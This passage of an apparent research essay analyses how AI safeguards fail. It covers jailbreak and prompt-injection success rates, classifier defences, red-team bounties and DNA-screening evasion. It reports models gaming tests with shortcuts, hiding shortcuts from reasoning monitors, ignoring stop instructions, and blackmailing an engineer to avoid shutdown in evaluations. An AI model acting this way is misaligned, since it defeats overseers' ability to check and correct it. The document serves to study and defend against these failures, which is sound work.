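The tests differ, so comparing the rows does not show how much the models improved. Within each row, the measured rate is below the rate predicted for independent tries, and the gap is widest after many tries. Attacks on Opus 4.6 reached 78.6% by the 200th try, but independent tries would have reached that rate by the eighth. The gap for Fable 5.1 is probably due to rounding. Attacks on it succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which predicts 1.0% after 15 tries.

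Repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts because some situations resist almost every try while others are easy. Suppose a safeguard blocks every try in half of all situations and misses 0.2% of tries in the other half. The average miss rate is 0.1%, but a thousand tries in a randomly chosen situation have a 43% chance of at least one success instead of 63%. Any variation in the miss rate between situations lowers this chance, as long as the average stays the same.

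Another of Gray Swan's tests shows the clustering of successes directly. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios in which Fable 5.1 worked as a coding agent. With an additional detector for injected instructions, 2.05% of the tries succeeded. If every try had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the scenarios. It did so in 18, with an average of about nine successes each, and failed on all 200 tries in the other 22.

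Clustering of misses also helps an attacker who can choose his target, since he can look for the easy scenarios. If misses were pure chance, a jailbreak wording that got through once would still fail 999 times out of 1,000 when tried again. Because a miss depends on the wording, a jailbreaker can reuse a successful one for other questions or publish it, and the company can find it and block it.

Attackers who adapt to a particular defence generally do much better against it than a fixed set of known attacks would suggest. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its attacker, the share of successful tries on the same 40 scenarios, without the additional detector, rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. With the detector, the stronger attacker's share was 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, two fewer than without the detector. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since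 the attacker had practised on the scenarios in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up, and repeated tries make it more likely that someone notices.

All the successful attacks by the stronger version came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request. The classifier flagged about 64% of the requests in that test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against misuse by users therefore sent much of the work to a model that third parties could manipulate more easily.

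Models differ widely on Gray Swan's 37-scenario benchmark. After 15 tries, attackers had succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from a company other than Fable 5.1's developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Attackers hardly need to persist at those rates, but they do at Fable 5.1's lower rate, which makes it worthwhile to limit the number of tries.

A detector can also make a large difference without changing the model. Anthropic tested a browser agent against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of tries succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In a later test of Fable 5.1, 29 of 1,100 tries succeeded without safeguards, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards. If the tries were independent, zero successes in 1,100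 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Learning from one example of each attack

If attackers can reuse a jailbreak that works, it matters how quickly the company can block it and similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this for six known types of jailbreak. The defender saw as little as one successful prompt of each type. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar prompts per type, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender used these to update its safeguards so that they could recognise variants before anyone sent them.

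Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using examples of jailbreaks to defend a model. The best was to retrain a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model. With one example of each type of jailbreak, this cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions the defender had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

Another method had a language model write regular expressions, which are text patterns much like the rules in a signature scanner. It cut attack success more than 15-fold on new prompts of the same types after one example, but it weakened considerably more on the modified versions. The retrained classifier also increased refusals of harmless requests the least. It improved dramatically with more generated examples, but only modestly when a more capable model wrote them. Generating more examples mostly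 takes computing, so the update cost U falls with the price of AI.

The measured coverage is high, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If all the modified attacks had worked before, blocking 93.6% of them would mean that 6.4% still worked, and ten independent tries would then have a 48% chance of at least one success. The researchers also wrote the modifications in advance, so nobody was adapting attacks to the updated defence. The target models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

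Rapid response also requires the company to notice a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that it could do so by reviewing answers after sending them. A block that arrives the next day hinders someone who wants help with a long project, but it does nothing about dangerous instructions that the user has already copied. Signature detection had the same limit for a hospital facing the first variant of a new malware family.

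### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers aim to prevent the first successful attack. The constitution is a written list of what the classifier should allow and block, for instance about chemical weapons. Language models use it to write training examples of both kinds. To cover a new topic, the company can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for attacks.

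The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for requests and another for answers. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chat service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system cheaper and harder to evade. Testing had shown that an answer could look harmless to a classifier that did not see the question, so they used an exchange classifier, which reads the question and follows the answer as the model writes it. The disguises that had beaten the earlier system also made the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. An attacker who disguises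 a request can therefore get worse answers, although Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

An exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it to read everything and pass on whatever looks suspicious. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second look, not a refusal. If the cheaper classifier costs a third as much as the expensive one and passes on 10% of traffic, the two together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive one on everything.

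The final system replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimated that, for a model of moderate size, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the system used 0.055 of the computation needed to run that classifier on all traffic, about an eighth of the earlier figure of 0.43.

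A probe has to score an answer before it is complete, and the beginning of a harmful answer is often harmless. The researchers therefore made two changes in training. They averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also gave the most weight to the places where its harm score was highest, so the probe incurred little penalty for rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

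The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifier, and averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. If two detectors each miss 2% of attacks and the company blocks whatever either one flags, an attack gets past both 0.04% of the time when their misses are unrelated, and 2% of the time when they miss the same attacks. Unrelated misses help the defender here, though an attacker who tries repeatedly benefits when the outcomes of his tries are unrelated.

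Paid testers looked for a single method of getting a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Harmless traffic refused |
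|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computing than the earlier pair, adding about 0.8% if the earlier pair added the 23.7% measured in 2025. Comparing refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the researchers' own version of the earlier system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more often than the two systems before it.

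The evidence on robustness is weaker. With only one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts on the final system, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 36,000, which is worse than the earlier system's one in 53,000. The three newer designs together provide better evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. Lowd and Meek's search with a full dictionary needed a number of tests against spam filters of the same order of magnitude as the 198,000 attempts on the final system, but those attempts found only one vulnerability.

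Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one who succeeded needed 30. At $60 an hour, the successful tester's time was worth $1,800 and all the testers' time about $104,000. The larger figure is the better estimate of V for an attacker who doesn't know whether he will succeed. A $400 update that blocks only that one method is cheap compared with either figure.

Professional attackers may do better than this group. Experts outside the testing programme found methods that worked across all the questions on the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Automation replaces hours of human work with computing, and would lower V as it did for malware. The method that beat the final system did not get all eight questions answered in the required detail, and no tester found one that did.

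### Cautious safeguards and verified accounts

Anthropic uses the same two-stage design to stop people from using its strongest models for cyberattacks. Attack and defence are much harder to tell apart here than they are for weapons, because security staff look for the same flaws as intruders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model then answered the user.

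An average over all sessions doesn't show which users the safeguards affect most. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that a weaker model took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in its general benchmark, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Those figures describe the safeguards at launch in June, and Anthropic's later tests show that Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive work.

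Three outside firms tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from the model alone, though in four sessions the testers got one with critical parts supplied by a second, less capable model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios built around code with a known flaw. In conversations, it got useful information on only 2 of 200 questions, both on topics that also have legitimate uses. These are good results for tests of this size, but if 10a Labs' tries were independent, no success in 6,700 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.045%. At that rate, 10,000 tries would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

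Anthropic also controls who gets an account with looser safeguards. Since November 2026 anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations that work in those fields must apply to use it through a verification programme. This allowlist of customers lets verified virologists avoid most of the blocks they would otherwise face.

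Verification raises the price of an account far above the $5 in the example, but it also makes the account more valuable to attackers. An attacker with an ordinary account still has to find a wording that gets through, while one who steals a verified account may not have to. The provider can cancel the stolen account, which makes every wording the attacker has prepared for it useless. Apple's certificates for company apps had the same weakness and the same remedy.

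### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order screen for sequences that encode certain dangerous proteins or come from certain pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues, found that screening software could not reliably detect sequences for proteins of concern that had been redesigned with open-source AI tools. The researchers then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the redesigned versions most likely to work like the originals.

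The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies, according to the journal's summary, which is included in *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the study by its co-author Eric Horvitz. Microsoft compares the effort to how security teams handle a software flaw. In the cost model's terms, each patch had high coverage because it caught many redesigned sequences at once. The defenders also made the variants themselves, as Peng and colleagues did with jailbreaks, so they did not have to wait for someone to place a dangerous order.

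Wittmann and colleagues did all of this on computers. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues point out in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* that the severity of the flaw remained unclear, since nobody had tested the variants in a laboratory. A malware author can check a variant by running it, and a jailbreaker can check a prompt by reading the answer. By contrast, software can redesign a protein cheaply, but showing that the new version still works takes a laboratory experiment, so V should include the cost of that experiment.

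## Safeguards against a model that is rewarded for passing them, 2025 to 2026

Spammers, jailbreakers and malware authors try to get past detectors, but a language model's bad outputs can come to pass one without any such intent. If someone keeps only the outputs that pass, the bad ones that remain are the kinds the detector misses.

Developers and users select a model's outputs in this way at several points:

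- In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to one request, a program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score.
- An AI agent may submit its work to an automatic check and try again after each failure until the check accepts something.
- In reinforcement learning, a program scores the outputs that a model produces in training, and each training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score the reward.

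Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it affects everyone who uses the model later, whereas best-of-n sampling affects one answer and an agent's retries affect one task.

### Keeping the best of many answers

The scores in best-of-n sampling often come from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Because its predictions contain errors, choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that were scored too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

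A made-up example shows how quality can rise and then fall as n grows. Rank all possible answers by score and give each a number between 0 and 1, so that an answer at 0.7 outscores 70% of the others. Suppose an answer's true quality equals this number, except that the top 1% are worthless answers that fool the reward model. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n sampling keeps is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1).

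A single answer averages 0.49. The average peaks at 0.81 for the best of ten and falls to 0.36 for the best of 100, so the user would have been better off with the first answer.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. A developer who knows the true quality of some answers can therefore look for the turning point and stop increasing selection there. Another remedy is to pick among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test of this on robot-control models, with 75 candidates per decision. A moderate amount of randomness improved the results, but no single setting was best for every measure and kind of error, so the benefit was modest. *Reinforcement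 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, warns that a larger n may make it easier to find language model outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

A check that only passes or fails each answer does much less harm. Suppose 89.9% of answers are good, 10% are bad and fail the check, and 0.1% are bad and pass. If the user gets the first answer that passes, it is bad about 0.11% of the time, however many answers the check rejected before it. The risk grows with the number of answers generated when a program also ranks the answers that passed and the undetected bad ones tend to score highest. If they always did, the top-ranked of 1,000 generated answers would be bad 63% of the time.

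### Retrying until the check accepts

A programmer might ask an agent to repair software and accept the repair once all the automatic tests pass. The agent can pass by fixing the fault or by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being a real fix and a 1% chance of being a shortcut that passes. If the agent stops at the first attempt that passes, one in six accepted repairs is a shortcut. On a harder task, where the chance of a real fix is only 0.1% and the chance of a shortcut is still 1%, ten in eleven accepted repairs are shortcuts.

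An agent allowed more attempts delivers shortcuts more often, although these proportions stay the same. On the harder task, an agent with ten attempts delivers a shortcut 9.5% of the time and usually has to report failure. With 100 attempts, it delivers one 61% of the time.

The example assumes blind guessing, but an agent can use error messages to adjust its next attempt. Its behavior may also depend on information about the check. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *why do models task game*, describes experiments in which DeepSeek v4 Pro's use of shortcuts depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success earned points. Some models also overrode instructions to undo their work, or kept improving it after being told that the task was closed. An instruction to stop may therefore fail to limit the number of attempts, so the software that runs the agent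 should enforce the limit.

### Forty-nine rounds of training

In training, each round of selection starts from the result of the previous one, so small advantages compound. Suppose a model's good outputs score 1.00, while its bad outputs take a shortcut that the scoring program wrongly rates as better work, and score 1.14. A check subtracts 1.08 from any output it flags. It wrongly flags about 1% of good outputs, so good outputs average 0.99. A bad output scores 0.06 if the check flags it and 1.14 if the check misses it.

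At the start of this example, 89.9% of outputs are good, 10% are bad and detectable, and 0.1% are bad and undetected, so the check catches 99% of bad outputs. Each round multiplies the share of each kind by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| After round | Good | Bad, detectable | Bad, undetected | Miss rate among bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
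| 1 | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.13% | 16% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.002% | 0.17% | 99% |
| 20 | 98.2% | about 0 | 1.8% | nearly 100% |
| 33 | 89.5% | about 0 | 10.5% | nearly 100% |
| 49 | 47.2% | about 0 | 52.8% | nearly 100% |

In the first three rounds of training, bad outputs fall from 10.1% to under 0.2%, but the check misses nearly all of those that remain. Their ratio to good outputs then grows by about 15% every round. Without anyone designing a variant or the check getting worse, bad outputs are as common by round 33 as they were at the start, and they overtake the good ones in round 49.

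A check that missed a tenth as many bad outputs at the start would delay the crossover by only 16 rounds, to round 65. A user who tries wordings at random would need ten times as many tries on average to get past the improved check, because his failures don't make his next try any better. Lowering the score of undetected bad outputs from 1.14 to 1.00 would delay the crossover far more, to round 677.

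Real training doesn't multiply shares by scores so neatly, but Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact rule for how a trait spreads. They call the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability its weight. For any fixed trait of outputs, the change in its average level equals the covariance between trait and weight, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, it reduces to

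p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀),

where p is the share of outputs with the trait, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without it. The change is small while the trait is rare, which is why the undetected outputs needed 20 rounds to reach 1.8% and only 29 more to pass half. If p is zero, the change is zero too, because training cannot reinforce something that the model never does.

The rule also covers traits that nobody scores. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that named one of the options, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, hints had almost no effect. With four options, a random hint is right 25% of the time, so the model learned to follow hints only when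 doing so improved its answers. The equation predicted the final effect of the hints to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows them.

The equation accounts for changes between two saved versions of a model, but it can't forecast the rest of a training run. The models were also small, at half a billion to two billion parameters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

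None of these experiments required the model to aim for a high score. Apollo Research and OpenAI have also looked for models that aim at whatever their grader rewards. They used made-up documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law, and then tested which it tried to satisfy. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

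### When the model's reasoning counts towards its score

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of a shortcut. This works only while the model keeps mentioning its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes what happened when the written reasoning counted towards the score in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

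A model that is penalized for mentioning shortcuts can raise its score by taking fewer of them or by mentioning fewer of them. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the beginning became 126 at the end. The model didn't mention 46 of these, up from 11. The number a reader of the reasoning could have caught fell only from 89 to 80, much less than the 61% drop in wording. The model probably discussed its shortcuts more briefly as well as less often. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

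In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the change. The result comes from one small run, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, so it supports the direction of the change in the worked example but not its speed. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The effect might be weaker in a model with less of that control.

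### Training on the test and training on the reasons

A developer can train a model on examples of good behaviour instead of penalising outputs that a check flags. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effects of this training generalise. Their test puts a model in fictional situations where it can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

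The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated scenarios that closely resembled the test. The assistant behaved well in every example, yet misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

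The researchers then tried conversations in which the user has the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These look unlike the test, where the AI has to act for itself. Three million tokens of advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of look-alike scenarios had, and the model also did better on an audit. The explanations in the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. When they skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

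In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The look-alike scenarios resemble a narrow signature, and the advice resembles a rule based on an invariant. Wider signature coverage usually takes more work and produces more false positives, but training on the advice took 28 times less data than training on the scenarios. However, it could teach a model to lecture its users or refuse ordinary requests, and a test that counts only misbehaviour would not reveal this.

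The comparison fails here because a hash that misses a new variant does no harm beyond failing to catch it, whereas training a model on scenarios that resemble the test makes the test less informative. A low score no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

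OpenAI has found a similar effect. Rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its scores on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in subject areas left out of training. The results were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

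### Checks that stay out of the reward

A held-out check is one whose results are never used in training. In the worked example, suppose the developer records what the check flags but no longer subtracts anything from the score. Every bad output now scores 1.14 and every good one 1.00, so bad outputs outnumber good ones by round 17 instead of round 49. The model gets worse faster, but the check still flags 99% of its bad outputs, because training no longer favours the ones it misses. After five rounds, the share of bad outputs rises from 10% to 18%. The developer can see that something is wrong, stop training, and repair the scoring that rewarded the shortcut.

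A held-out check doesn't prevent anything by itself, and it is only partly protected from selection. A developer who compares several training runs and keeps the one with the fewest flags also selects for models that evade the check. If each choice were as strong as one round in the example, ten choices would raise the ratio of undetected to good outputs about fourfold, and forty-nine would raise it about a thousandfold. Developers can therefore consult the check now and then without making it useless, provided they don't automate the choice and repeat it hundreds of times.

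Publishing a test can also spoil it, since later models may be trained on text that describes it. Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining text could not have included the published scenario.

Probes that read a model's internal activations, as Anthropic's do, may also stop measuring the right thing even if nobody has selected against them, because training can change how a model represents a concept, as Soubki and colleagues point out. They avoided this in their experiment by freezing the layers they measured, which they say may be impractical in realistic training. Without freezing those layers, a developer would have to revalidate the probe as training proceeds.

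It therefore matters how a developer obtained a low rate of cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The fall is good news if the developers used neither the tests in that report nor similar ones in training. Otherwise, some of it could resemble the first three rounds of the worked example, when flags disappeared and undetected shortcuts slowly became more common.

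### How a model in training differs from a malware author

The cost model assumed that an attacker pays V for each variant and a defender pays U for each signature, but in training the developer pays for both. Cheaper outputs give no opponent an advantage, because the developer decides how many rounds to run and what to reward in each. Selection also stops when training stops, while a malware author keeps producing variants for as long as it is profitable.

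A developer can keep every output that the model produces in training, whereas an antivirus company has to wait until someone finds a sample. At the start of the worked example, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding one that the check misses. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or $15,000 at $60 an hour. After 30 rounds, 7% of outputs are of this kind, so reading about 40 is enough and costs $200. Reading a random sample throughout training is therefore a cheap way to discover the problem before round 49, if people can recognise the outputs that the check misses.

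The developer also controls who can test against the detector. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and test against it, but a model gets feedback from a check only if someone puts the check's verdict into the reward or shows it to the model.

Most importantly, a developer can change the model, whereas an antivirus company can block a criminal's programs but can't change the criminal. The developer can go back to an earlier saved version, correct the reward and train again, though this works less reliably than it sounds. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated what happens when developers delete the examples that show a bad trait from a model's training data. This filtering, which is a signature approach to training data, often worked surprisingly poorly. Gemini still picked up traits such as confusion about the date, and blackmail in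 a contrived scenario, largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the questions did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the remaining data carried the traits.

A capable model may also produce outputs that escape a check without many attempts. A spammer has to test messages to learn what a filter blocks, but a model may have already learned from its training text how such checks usually work, or may work it out from the task. In the worked example, if half of the bad outputs escaped the check at the start instead of 1%, they would overtake the good ones in round 21. The limit on how many mistakes an attacker can force on a learner does not help here, because it assumes that the features to be learned stay fixed, while a model in training keeps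 changing what it can do.

The consequences of a miss also differ, because a malware infection usually affects one computer or organisation, while every copy of a model shares the same trait. If a developer runs 10,000 test scenarios on a model and finds no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use. At that rate, a model that handles a billion tasks a week would misbehave about 300,000 times a week. In practice, test scenarios are not a random sample, and the worst scenarios may be ones nobody thought to include.

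Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They also judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. While that holds, a developer can tolerate discovering a miss after release, then correct the training and replace the model. An antivirus company does the same when it learns of a new malware family from its first victims. If a single failure could do irreversible damage, retraining the model afterwards would help much less, and the miss rate before release would matter most.
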